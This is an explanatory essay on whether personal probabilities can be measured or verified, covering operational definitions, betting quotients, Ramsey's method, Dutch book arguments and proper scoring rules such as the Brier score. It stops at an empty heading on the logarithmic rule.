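# Can personal probabilities be verified? Degrees of belief, measurement and long-run frequency

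## What it would mean to measure a probability

A personal probability is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly someone expects an event. Weather forecasters publish numbers that look like this every day, usually as percentages. Philosophers and statisticians have argued for about a century over whether such a number can be right or wrong, as a stated length can, and what observations would settle the question.

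Suppose a forecaster says on Monday evening that there is a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. The National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (2007) explains that "rain" here means at least 0.01 inch at a particular point within a set period, typically twelve hours. Anyone with a rain gauge at that point can find out on Tuesday evening whether it rained, but the result can't show whether 70 percent was the right probability. Rain is also consistent with the forecasts of a rival who said 60 percent and another who said 95, and all three forecasts allow for a dry day. A single day's weather can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent.

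The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made the same point with a die in *Probability and Induction* (1938). Someone expects with probability 5/6 to throw a number greater than 1. A throw of 1 does not refute this, because 5/6 allows for it. A throw of 4 does not prove it either, because a 4 could turn up even if the probability of beating 1 were only 1/6. Reichenbach granted that a success fits a high probability better than a failure does, but one throw cannot distinguish 5/6 from 3/4. Saying only "more probable" or "less probable" instead of giving numbers does not help. If two mutually exclusive events have probabilities 1/6 and 1/4 and the second happens, that does not prove it was the likelier one, because the less likely event could also have happened.

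### Operational definitions

Physicists had already met this kind of trouble with concepts that everybody thought they understood. The best-known response came from Percy Bridgman, an American physicist who worked on very high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his experiments went so far beyond earlier ones that every known pressure gauge broke down, so he had to work out what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. His answer, for concepts in general, was the operational definition, which gives a concept its meaning by the procedure for measuring it.

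Bridgman (1927) used length as his main example in *The Logic of Modern Physics*. He argued that to know what length is, a physicist needs to know only how to find the length of any object. He contrasted this with Isaac Newton's "absolute time", which Newton had described by its properties, as something that flows evenly without regard to anything external. Every known procedure for measuring time compares one thing with another, so none of them measures absolute time. Bridgman concluded that the phrase has no meaning, which is a stronger claim than saying that absolute time does not exist.

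Bridgman took his model from Albert Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. In his popular book *Relativity*, Einstein imagined lightning striking a railway embankment at two distant places, A and B. He wrote that the word "simultaneous" has no meaning in physics until there is a way to test whether the two flashes happened at the same time, however sure people feel that they understand it. Even if an able meteorologist worked out that lightning must always strike A and B together, he argued, a physicist would still have to test the claim. Einstein proposed measuring the line from A to B and placing an observer at the midpoint, with two mirrors that bring both places into view. The flashes are simultaneous if the observer sees them together.

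This looks circular. The test seems to work only if light takes equally long from A and from B, and nobody could check that without already being able to compare times at distant places. Einstein replied that the equality is a stipulation, not a claim about the nature of light, and that a definition of simultaneity need only yield an empirical decision in every real case. Bridgman concluded that, because the procedure involves an observer, anyone who had attended to it would have allowed that simultaneity might depend on how the observer moves, well before the physics required it.

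Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did as much as anyone to build a theory of probability as belief, adopted this idea directly. His Paris lectures, published in 1937, refer to Bridgman's book, and Suppes quotes the key passage in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*. De Finetti held that a notion is "only a word without meaning" until someone knows how to verify in practice the statements that contain it. One of his examples was Einstein's light signals. Another was the old mathematical puzzle of whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 1/2. The running totals alternate between 1 and 0, so the series has no sum in the ordinary sense, but the averages of those totals approach 1/2. Mathematicians resolved the puzzle by specifying which kind of limit they meant.

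Few philosophers now accept strict operationalism. Carl Hempel objected that every new instrument would introduce a new concept, leaving science with many separate concepts of length and temperature. Bridgman himself later conceded that equating meaning with operations had gone too far. The most awkward objection for probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Donald Gillies, is that if the procedure completely defines the concept, nobody can ask whether the procedure is any good. Suppose that "the forecaster's probability" meant whatever number the forecaster writes down on request. A bored forecaster who writes 70 every evening would then, by definition, have a probability of 70 percent every evening, leaving nothing to investigate. Measuring a probability still requires a procedure, but it must be possible to discover that the procedure is a bad one.

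### What makes a magnitude measurable

Length meets that condition, and it is worth seeing how.

First, measuring a length is repeatable. One person can lay a rod along the edge of a building plot, mark where it ends, move it up to the mark, and count how often it fits. Someone else can do the same tomorrow, taking care over conditions such as the rod's temperature. The readings need not agree perfectly. The mathematician Richard von Mises observed in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* that a tape marked only in whole centimetres gives the same length for a table every time. He attributed this exact agreement to the choice of a large enough unit. A finer instrument does not always help, because the earth's crust is not rigid enough for a distance of 200 metres to stay constant to a thousandth of a millimetre.

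Degrees of belief may well have values only to a limited precision. A forecaster who looks at the same charts twice might say 70 percent and then 65, in which case the belief has a value to within about ten points but not to the nearest point. Ordinary language is even less precise. The National Weather Service uses "likely" for both 60 and 70 percent.

The physicist Giulio D'Agostini, who defends the belief view, writes in *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum* that a degree of belief is not measurable because it holds at a given instant. Taken literally, this seems too strong, since a car's speed also belongs to an instant and a speedometer can measure it. D'Agostini's remark comes in a discussion of past and future frequencies, and it is more plausible as a warning against measuring a belief by counting outcomes.

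A magnitude like length also stays the same when the procedure for measuring it changes. Astronomers can't lay rods to the moon, so they measure the distance by timing a light signal there and back. Bridgman thought that, strictly, this makes two concepts, and that physicists may use one name for both only if the procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both can be used. There must also be a reason why the two procedures measure the same quantity, because matching numbers can be a coincidence. *Operationism again*, a paper on Bridgman's influence in psychology, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. For degrees of belief, the test is whether the prices a person will pay for bets give the same figure as the forecasts that person makes under a penalty for error, and whether there is a reason why they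 should.

Finally, a length has consequences that anyone can check without measuring it again. A table 80 centimetres wide goes through a 90-centimetre doorway, and if tables kept getting stuck, people would start to doubt the tape measure. Personal probability seems most open to criticism on this point. *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher’s complaint that such probabilities measure "merely psychological tendencies" and are of no use to science. Fisher would have been right if a degree of belief allowed predictions only about what the believer will say or bet next.

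### Belief and frequency

Whether a forecast of 70 percent implies anything beyond the forecaster's own belief depends partly on what one takes a probability to be. NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014) asked two meteorologists what "a 20 percent chance of rain" means. Eli Jacks of the National Weather Service answered that there is a 20 percent chance of measurable rain at any specific point in the forecast area, which specifies the event but doesn't explain "chance". Jason Samenow of *The Washington Post* explained the chance as a count, saying that measurable rain would fall in two of every ten weather situations like this one.

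Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and de Finetti in Italy separately developed the belief reading of probability in the 1920s and 1930s. On this reading, a probability is a particular person's degree of belief, given the information that person has at a particular time. Two forecasters with different charts can hold different probabilities for the same rain without either being mistaken about any fact. De Finetti defined degrees of belief operationally, by the bets a person would accept. D'Agostini, in *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, defends this as a proper operational definition even though hardly anyone places the bets, because physicists do not take the definitions of many of their own quantities literally either.

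A degree of belief is difficult to measure because the event does not show how strongly anyone expected it. Tuesday's rain is the same whether the forecaster was confident or doubtful. Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, added that feelings of expectation vary with temperament, since optimists overestimate the chance of getting what they want and pessimists underestimate it. He argued that because people use probabilities to correct such feelings, a probability cannot simply be the feeling.

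Counting later outcomes does not always measure a personal probability either. D'Agostini's *Role and meaning of subjective probability* gives the example of a box of five balls, of which anything from none to all five may be white. A person who regards the six possibilities as equally likely draws a white ball and puts it back. The draw rules out a box with no white balls and favours boxes with more of them, so the probabilities of one, two, three, four and five white balls are now 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Multiplying each by that box's share of white balls and adding the results gives a probability of 11/15, or about 73 percent, that the next ball will be white. If the person keeps drawing and replacing balls, the share of white draws will settle in the long run at 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, not at 73, even though 73 percent was the correct probability given the information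 available after the first draw.

The frequency reading bases probability on counts of outcomes. In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises held that probability theory describes only repetitive events. One example is a large group of healthy men aged 40, with a 1 recorded for each man who reaches his 41st birthday and a 0 for each who does not. The share of 1s, or relative frequency of survival, varies less and less as the series grows. Von Mises idealised such a series as an endless one, a "kollektiv", in which the share has an exact limit that stays the same under any rule for selecting entries based on earlier results. He defined probability as this limit. He answered the objection that every real series is finite by noting that every real straight line is finite too, yet geometry still uses infinite ones.

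On this reading, a probability can be observed, at least in principle, but it is hard to apply to a single day such as tomorrow. Von Mises insisted that a probability never belongs to a single event by itself, and he refused even to discuss the probability that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth. Because tomorrow happens only once, a forecaster has to place it in a series of similar days to apply a frequency to it. Von Mises accepted that one event can belong to several series and have a different probability in each. The probability can therefore depend on which days count as similar, and Samenow's phrase "weather situations like it" doesn't settle that. Reichenbach, who shared the frequency view, allowed talk of a single event's probability as a "fictitious" way of speaking that is useful for deciding what to do.

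What happens tomorrow cannot confirm a probability read as a degree of belief about tomorrow. A probability read as a frequency can be confirmed, though strictly speaking it is not about tomorrow. De Finetti connected the two readings through exchangeability, the judgement that the order of results in a series makes no difference to the probability of the series. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, holds that the belief reading won credibility among statisticians only with this connection.

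### Three questions about one forecast

When people ask whether a forecast of 70 percent is correct, they may have quite different things in mind.

Someone who hears a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain may want to know whether the forecaster believes that number, which is a question about measurement. A forecaster might privately put the chance at 50 percent and announce 70, because listeners who get soaked complain more than listeners who carry an umbrella for nothing. The announced number then differs from the forecaster's belief, whether or not it rains.

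People who ask whether a personal probability can be verified may want to know whether it is consistent with the person's other beliefs. Someone who gives 70 percent to rain and 50 percent to no rain is inconsistent, because the two should add up to 100 percent, and we can see this without observing the weather. If the person will buy tickets that pay 1 at prices of 0.70 for rain and 0.50 for no rain, the two tickets cost 1.20 together and exactly one of them pays, so the person loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

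People who ask whether a probability can be verified may instead want to know whether the belief fits the world. In a desert town where it rains one day in fifty, a forecaster might sincerely give a 70 percent chance of rain and a 30 percent chance of dry weather every day. Those numbers accurately measure the forecaster's beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent with each other, but the forecasts are dreadful.

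Most work on this last question uses calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and relative frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time. Checking this means counting across many forecasts instead of repetitions of one event, for example by taking all the days on which the forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain and counting how many had rain. A count of this kind can reproduce D'Agostini's 73 percent, although repeated draws from the one box cannot. If someone fills many boxes so that all six mixtures are equally common, draws one ball from each and puts it back, then draws again only from the boxes that gave white, about 73 percent of the second draws will be white.

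## Measuring a degree of belief by bets and preferences

De Finetti measured degrees of belief by prices. In *Theory of Probability* he took a person's probability for an event to be the sure gain that the person values the same as a gain of one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who values 70 cents the same as a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow has a degree of belief of 0.7 in rain. The price the person considers fair for the ticket, divided by its payout, is the person's betting quotient.

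Betting odds carry the same information. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, converts odds of m to n into a probability of m/(m + n). In his example, someone who sees no advantage to either side in a bet that risks one dollar to win nine if there was once life on Mars has a probability of 1/10 for past life there. The same person would think one dollar the right price for a ticket worth ten dollars if there was life. A price of one cent for a ten-dollar ticket on intelligent life would correspond to a probability of 1/1000.

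When people are asked to name a price for a bet, a buyer has reason to name a low one and a seller a high one. De Finetti, in his Paris lectures of 1937, dealt with this by letting the stake be positive or negative. The person names one rate, and the opponent then chooses whether the person must buy or sell at that rate, much as one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece.

### Ramsey's scale of value

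The price someone offers for a bet depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Someone who offers only 30 cents for the dollar ticket on rain may doubt that it will rain, or may be short of cash. Richard Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, describes Ramsey's problem as separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to a choice. Ramsey's solution, in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, does not require money.

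He began with a proposition whose truth makes no difference in itself to the person, which he called "ethically neutral". For most people a stranger's coin landing heads would do. Suppose Anna would rather have a watch than a pencil. She can have the watch if the coin lands heads and the pencil if it lands tails, or the other way round. If she does not mind which, her degree of belief in heads is one half. To see why, write h for that degree of belief, and w and z for the values she puts on the watch and the pencil. Her indifference means that

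hw + (1 − h)z = hz + (1 − h)w,

which simplifies to (2h − 1)(w − z) = 0. She prefers the watch, so w and z differ, and h must be 1/2. This step needs no figure for what either prize is worth to her.

Anna can use the coin to build a scale of value. She assigns 0 to the pencil and 100 to the watch. If she would accept a radio as readily as a toss of the coin between the watch and the pencil, the radio is halfway between them, at 50. If she would accept an armchair as readily as a toss between the watch and the radio, the armchair is at 75. She can keep halving the intervals for as long as she has definite preferences.

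Now the weather comes in. Anna may have the armchair for certain, or else the watch if it rains tomorrow and the pencil if it stays dry. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in rain is 0.75. Ramsey's general formula, for a proposition p, is

degree of belief in p = (value of the sure prize − value of the prize if p is false) / (value of the prize if p is true − value of the prize if p is false).

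The choice of 0 and 100 doesn't affect the measured degree of belief. If the pencil had the value 10 and the watch 210, the armchair would have 160, and (160 − 10)/(210 − 10) is again 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* compares such a scale with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. However, each prize must be worth the same to Anna whether or not it rains, so an umbrella would be a poor prize for measuring her belief about rain.

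As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Ramsey's definition presupposes that the probabilities of a proposition and its denial add up to 1. The equation for the coin uses this assumption when it gives tails the weight 1 − h. Suppose someone believed in rain to degree 0.6 and in no rain to degree 0.5. Ramsey's procedure could not record those two beliefs as they stand. It would yield one figure for rain if the watch were the prize for rain and another if the watch were the prize for a dry day, and by Ramsey's own conditions such a person would have no definite degree of belief to measure. De Finetti's procedure elicits the two prices separately, so it can record the conflict.

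### Sure losses

If that person trades at their betting quotients, with tickets that pay 100, they will pay 110 for a pair that is certain to return 100, a sure loss like the one at the earlier prices of 0.70 and 0.50. If the quotients were 0.4 and 0.5, the opponent would buy the pair from them for 90 and collect 100. The person avoids a sure loss both as buyer and as seller only if the two quotients add up to exactly 1.

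Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Jeffrey explains that in British racing slang, a book is the set of bets a bookmaker has accepted, and a Dutch book is one on which the bookmaker loses however the race turns out. A person's degrees of belief are coherent if no finite set of bets, at prices that person considers fair, guarantees them a loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses payoff tables to show how breaking each basic law of probability leads to a sure loss. Someone who quotes a negative quotient for rain, such as −0.10, is willing to pay another person 0.10 to take a ticket, and then owes that person a further 1 if it rains. The loss is 0.10 if it stays dry and 1.10 if it rains. A quotient other than 1 for something certain, such as "it will rain or it won't", also guarantees a loss. At 0.90 the opponent buys the ticket and collects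 1, and at 1.10 the opponent sells the ticket and pays out 1, so the person loses 0.10 in both cases.

The remaining law is additivity, and Jeffrey argues for it with an election in which exactly three of the candidates are sages. A ticket that pays if any sage wins is worth the same, whoever wins, as three tickets together, one on each sage. Suppose a person prices the three tickets at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 but the combined ticket at 0.5. An opponent can sell the person the combined ticket for 0.5, buy the other three from them for 0.4, and gain 0.1 whatever the result.

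The same constraint applies to conditional beliefs, through bets that are cancelled if the condition is not met. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to a fall in the barometer tonight and 0.4 to a fall followed by rain, and quotes 0.7 for a ticket on rain whose price is refunded if the barometer does not fall. An opponent buys that ticket for 0.7, then sells the person a ticket on "fall and rain" for 0.4 and seven-tenths of a ticket on "no fall" for 0.35. The payouts cancel in every case, but the person has received 0.7 and spent 0.75, and so loses 0.05 whatever happens. The only price for the conditional ticket that avoids a sure loss is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is the value given by the usual formula for conditional probability.

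De Finetti also proved the converse, that quotients obeying these laws never expose anyone to a sure loss from a finite number of bets. A bet at a person's fair price averages zero when its possible results are weighted by that person's own quotients. For example, a rain ticket bought at 0.6 gains 0.4 with weight 0.6 and loses 0.6 with weight 0.4. Any combination of such bets also averages zero, so it cannot lose in every outcome, because its average would then be negative.

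Writers disagree about whether the argument extends to infinitely many bets. Jeffrey extends it to an endless list of candidates, and answers the objection that infinitely many tickets would need too much paper by replacing them with one ticket that pays a dollar if any of the sages wins. De Finetti refused to make this stronger rule, countable additivity, a law of probability. It would forbid someone to regard every positive whole number as equally likely to be drawn, because each number would have to get probability zero, and the zeros do not add up to 1. According to *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability* (Elliot 2019), most mathematical textbooks adopt the rule because it makes the theory simpler and more powerful.

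Jeffrey treats the talk of being fleeced by bookmakers as a way of dramatising an inconsistency, not as advice on betting. Someone who pays one price for the sage ticket and another for the three separate tickets has valued the same goods differently under two descriptions. That is a mistake in the person's opinions even if they never meet a bookmaker who could exploit it.

Still, this theorem is about prices, and it supports a conclusion about beliefs only if we also assume that the prices match the beliefs. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek says that all such arguments rely on this assumption. Elliot likewise separates the theorem from the argument that philosophers build on it. He finds that argument compelling but not obvious.

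### What coherence leaves untested

A person who is sure that it rains on every odd-numbered day and on no others will pay up to 1 for a rain ticket on the 3rd of the month and nothing for one on the 4th. The person's quotients for rain and no rain add up to 1 every day, and no opponent can put together a set of tickets that is bound to win, because the weather might turn out just as the person expects. After the first dry odd-numbered day, the person has lost money and been wrong. The loss came from the weather, since another person with the same quotients would have lost nothing in a world where it did rain only on odd-numbered days, and on all of them.

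Coherence therefore rules out certain combinations of beliefs but leaves each single belief free, much as a logically consistent story can be entirely false. Hájek has complained that followers of de Finetti, who require only coherence and a rule for learning from evidence, allow states of belief that "we would normally call crazy". Joseph Berkovitz quotes the complaint in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* and replies that it gets de Finetti wrong. On his reading, de Finetti also required a person to reach probabilities by rigorous inductive reasoning from all the available information, and coherence is the lesser of the two demands. That may answer Hájek's complaint, but it doesn't help with measurement, because no set of bets can reveal whether someone reasoned well in setting a price. Until the weather was known, the believer in wet odd-numbered days would pass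 every test of this kind.

Some beliefs can't even be tested for coherence by bets. Jeffrey admits that if there was life on Mars, his ticket may still not be worth ten dollars to its holder, who can't cash it until somebody finds out. He still applies the laws of probability to Mars, because he thinks they ought to be the same for planets as for ball games. De Finetti was stricter and gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify. Berkovitz explains that if nobody ever settles a bet, nobody loses it, so coherent betting quotients can't be told from incoherent ones. De Finetti did not say exactly how verifiable an event had to be. He thought the notion was vague, with degrees and shades of meaning, and he allowed highly idealised verification in some cases.

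### Large stakes and small ones

So far we have interpreted prices as if 100 were worth exactly a hundred times as much as 1. For most people it is worth less than that, and the difference can be large enough to spoil the measurement.

Suppose someone owns 100 and values wealth by its logarithm, so that going from 50 to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 200. This person believes in rain to degree 0.5 and is thinking of buying a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. At a price of x the person will end up with 200 − x in wet weather and 100 − x in dry. The purchase makes the person neither better nor worse off when the average of the two logarithms equals the logarithm of 100, which means that

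(200 − x)(100 − x) = 10,000.

The solution is about 38.2, so an observer who read the price as a belief would record 0.38 for someone whose degree of belief is 0.5. De Finetti's procedure requires a single price at which the person would either buy or sell, but this person would refuse to sell such a ticket for less than about 61.8. As the ticket's payoff gets smaller, both prices, as fractions of that payoff, approach the person's degree of belief.

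| Payout of the ticket | Highest buying price, as a fraction of the payout | Lowest selling price, as a fraction of the payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.382 | 0.618 |

Large stakes can also make coherent beliefs look incoherent. Asked separately about a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain, each paying 100, this person offers 38.2 for either one. The quotients add up to 0.76, whereas coherent degrees of belief would add up to 1. But once the person holds the rain ticket, the no-rain ticket works as insurance and its value to the person rises to 61.8, so the two together are worth the full 100 they pay. The sure-loss argument assumes that prices stay the same whatever tickets a person already holds, and with large stakes they do not.

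Ramsey's method removes this distortion, at least in theory. The person would accept a sure gift of as little as about 41.4 in place of a toss of the coin for 100, because 41.4 raises their wealth to the point halfway, in value to them, between 100 and 200. They would also be equally willing to take 41.4 for certain or 100 only if it rains. De Finetti's sure gain, read directly in money, gives a degree of belief in rain of 0.41, whereas Ramsey's formula gives 0.5 because it places the gift of 41.4 at the middle of the scale.

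De Finetti preferred to keep money as the stakes and make the amounts small, but he also saw that people may not care enough about a small bet to think about it. If somebody's degree of belief in an event is 0.5 and they carelessly price a ticket that pays 1 on that event at 0.6, they can expect to lose at most 0.1. If the unit is a cent, that is a tenth of a cent, which is little reason to spend a minute thinking. A stake large enough to hold a person's attention may also be large enough to distort the price. The width of the range that avoids both problems varies with the person's wealth, and the measurer can't find it from the betting quotient itself.

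### Owners, abstainers and bookmakers

Other distortions do not shrink with the stake. An owner who believes her football team has a 40 percent chance of winning the final might refuse, out of loyalty, to sell a ticket on it for 0.4 or even 0.6, because she would then stand to profit from its defeat. Her selling price is therefore higher than her degree of belief. A less sentimental owner with the same belief could distort the price in the opposite direction. If losing the final would cost the club a great deal, she may gladly pay more than 0.6 for a ticket on the other team as insurance.

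Ramsey's demand for an ethically neutral proposition avoids part of this problem, since the owner must set up her scale with something like a coin toss rather than the final. But her belief about the final still has to be measured, and any prize she gets if her team wins comes on top of the win itself. She would therefore have to compare whole packages, such as "we win and I get the radio" against "we lose and I get the watch". Philosophers have also questioned whether a person can count on finding any perfectly neutral proposition.

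Someone who refuses to bet, perhaps for religious reasons, can still have beliefs about the weather, and may take a raincoat to work whenever the sky darkens. So a degree of belief can't simply be the price a person would pay for a bet. If it were, this person would have no opinion about rain, or would have a degree of belief of zero in both rain and no rain. Ramsey had part of an answer: in a sense everyone bets all the time, since a person who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. Carrying a raincoat is likewise evidence of a belief about rain, but it shows only that the degree of belief is above the threshold at which the coat seems worth the bother, and that threshold depends on how much the person minds getting wet.

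A bettor who knows her opponent's opinion may also have reason to quote a number other than her own degree of belief. Suppose that Anna believes in rain to degree 0.5 and knows that the bookmaker believes in it to degree 0.8. The bookmaker will buy any ticket priced below 0.8. Anna expects only to break even if she quotes 0.5, but by quoting 0.79 she can sell for 0.79 a ticket that she thinks is worth 0.5. Her best quotient therefore depends on what she thinks the bookmaker believes, and hardly at all on her own opinion of the weather. Elliot argues that the betting definition of degrees of belief is often wrong because people can anticipate the direction of the bet.

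The problem is even worse if the bookmaker knows more than the bettor. A bookmaker who already knows tomorrow's weather can buy Anna's ticket if it is going to rain and sell her one if it isn't, so she loses whatever she quotes, unless she quotes 0 or 1 and turns out to be right. Suppose this time that her degree of belief in rain is 0.7. If she honestly quotes 0.7, she loses 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry, an expected loss of 0.42. If she quotes 1, she loses nothing if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, an expected loss of 0.30. She therefore expects to lose less by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. Her losses also don't show that her beliefs are incoherent, because the bookmaker picks his side using knowledge she lacks. A sure loss reveals a fault in someone's beliefs only if the opponent can arrange it without knowing anything about the weather.

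De Finetti came to share the worry about opponents. Berkovitz reports that in 1937 de Finetti considered it "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal a person's probabilities, but that he later moved to a procedure without a bookmaker. In this procedure, the person incurs a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the outcome.

### Does the bet define the belief?

We can say that the price differs from the belief in all these cases only if the belief is something other than the price. De Finetti's own wording is ambiguous about whether the two are distinct. He asked for an "operational definition" of probability, in the manner of Bridgman, and in *Theory of Probability* he wrote of a scheme of decisions that reveals the value that will "by definition" be called a person's probability. Most commentators have taken him to mean that a degree of belief is just a disposition to bet.

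Berkovitz thinks they have misread de Finetti. He argues that de Finetti meant by an operational definition one that makes measurement possible. The passage where de Finetti explains the phrase supports this, since it describes the procedure as using a person's observable decisions to test opinions that can't be observed directly. Berkovitz also points to de Finetti's worries about the value of money and the bookmaker's influence. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek had already noticed that someone who held that the quotient is the belief could not have had these worries. The change of procedure is further evidence. If bets had defined probability, de Finetti would have had to redefine it when he gave them up, and Berkovitz finds no sign in the texts that he thought he was doing so.

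Berkovitz rejects as incoherent the idea that a bet can both define a degree of belief and measure it. Gillies made a similar objection to operational definitions in general. A voltmeter can misread a car battery because the battery has a voltage before anyone connects the meter. An operation that defines a quantity cannot misread it, because the quantity has no value independent of the operation.

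A subtler proposal is that people start with comparisons, such as thinking rain more likely than snow, and that betting measures these comparisons and defines the numbers. It has some support in de Finetti, who in 1937 presented comparison as the everyday idea of probability and was glad to start from it because it did not involve money. Berkovitz objects that betting does not guarantee that the numbers will match the earlier comparisons. He adds that people are often asked to bet on things they have never considered, and so have no earlier comparisons to measure. They start reasoning when someone proposes the bet, and that reasoning produces the number.

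That last point seems to count against Berkovitz's own reading as well. If the offer of a bet leads a person to form an opinion, the price does not measure an opinion the person already held. Ramsey had noticed a milder version of this problem. He wrote that proposing a bet may alter the state of opinion, just as placing a charge in an electric field to measure it may disturb the field. The effect is probably slight for a forecaster who has studied the charts all afternoon, but it may account for the whole number given by someone stopped in the street and asked about next year's harvest. The most one can say for the measurement view in such cases seems to be that the bet measures the opinion the person holds after thinking about the question.

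Jeffrey also treated bets as measuring instruments and compared them to thermometers. A thermometer indicates the temperature when conditions are right, but its reading is not the temperature itself. The comparison fits the cases above fairly well. A thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high for the air around it, just as the loyal owner's price is too high for her degree of belief. A cold thermometer in a thimbleful of hot water cools the water, changing the temperature it is meant to measure.

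In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Eriksson and Hájek reject the definition of degrees of belief in terms of preferences, and they are also not satisfied with the view that preferences measure belief as a thermometer measures temperature. One of their counterexamples to the definition is a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences. He may be fairly confident of rain while caring nothing for money, watches or a dry robe, and then neither a betting price nor Ramsey's indifferences can reveal his confidence. The argument requires only that such a mind is possible, even if one doubts that a mind with no preferences at all would go on forming opinions about the weather. If it is possible, believing something to a certain degree can't consist in being disposed to choose in a certain way.

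They object that comparing a bet to a thermometer reading leaves open what the bet measures. They conclude that "degree of belief" is a primitive concept, which has no definition in terms of bets or choices and gets its content from its place in the whole theory of rational belief and decision. People used thermometers for two centuries before physicists could explain temperature by the motion of molecules, and in the meantime they improved the instruments by comparing them with one another, so treating the concept as primitive is less evasive than it may sound.

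Ramsey himself moved some way towards defining probability by its role in a theory of choice. According to its published summary, his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaces the psychological reading of probability in his earlier essay. The new reading makes probability a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A degree of belief is then only as secure as that theory. If a person's choices do not fit any assignment of values and probabilities, Ramsey's method gives no number, and we cannot tell from this alone whether the person's beliefs were inconsistent or the theory was wrong.

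For someone who wants to know whether a forecaster believes the announced 70 percent, the difference between Jeffrey's view and that of Eriksson and Hájek matters less than their shared rejection of the definition. On either view, a betting quotient is evidence about a belief, and it can be poor evidence. A quotient of 0.7 is good evidence of a belief near 0.7 if the person stakes a modest sum, has no other interest in the outcome and faces an opponent with no better information. The same quotient from the owner of a team is weak evidence, and one would want to see what else she does.

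## Measuring a degree of belief by penalties for error

De Finetti's later procedure uses a schedule of penalties instead of a bookmaker. The forecaster reports a probability q for rain, and the penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. The penalty for a report of 0.7 is therefore 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a squared penalty for grading weather forecasts, which statisticians call the Brier score.

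Penalties remove the bookmaker's influence, and de Finetti also expected them to improve psychological experiments on how people judge probabilities, according to *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) attribute his later interest in penalties to his recognition that, unlike betting, they give a person a reason to report honestly. Anna could gain by quoting 0.79 to the bookmaker when her degree of belief was 0.5, but the squared penalty depends only on her own report and the weather.

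She doesn't even have to state a probability. In his lecture *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity* (2018), Philip Dawid showed a table of Brier penalties, multiplied by 100, and then the same table without its column of probabilities. A person can simply pick the pair of penalties they would most like to face, and the measurer looks up the probability that goes with it. These are some of the rows, with rain as the event:

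| Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 49 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 |

### Why the error is squared

Suppose a forecaster believes in rain to degree p and reports q. Weighting the two possible penalties by the forecaster's own degrees of belief gives an expected penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

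The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero if the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects the smallest penalty by reporting p. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.22 for a report of 0.6 and 0.30 for a report of 1. For the same reason, someone choosing from the table can expect the smallest penalty from the row nearest to their degree of belief.

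A penalty is called a proper scoring rule if no report has a smaller expected penalty than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a larger expected penalty.

A seemingly simpler penalty, the plain error (1 − q if it rains and q if it stays dry), gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. The expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which for a belief of 0.7 equals 0.7 − 0.4q. The expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the forecaster does best to claim certainty. Anna faced the same losses when she bet against a bookmaker who already knew the weather. Under this absolute penalty, everyone whose belief is above one half should report 1 and everyone whose belief is below it should report 0, so the measurer learns only which outcome each person thinks is more likely.

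The difference arises from how each penalty changes when the report changes slightly. Under the absolute penalty, raising the report by 0.01 always lowers the penalty by 0.01 if it rains and raises it by 0.01 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks rain is more likely than not will therefore keep raising the report until it reaches 1. Under the squared penalty, raising the report from 0.7 to 0.71 lowers the penalty by about 0.006 if it rains and raises it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. For someone whose degree of belief in rain is 0.7, the expected decrease and increase balance, because 0.7 × 0.006 equals 0.3 × 0.014.

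### The logarithmic rule

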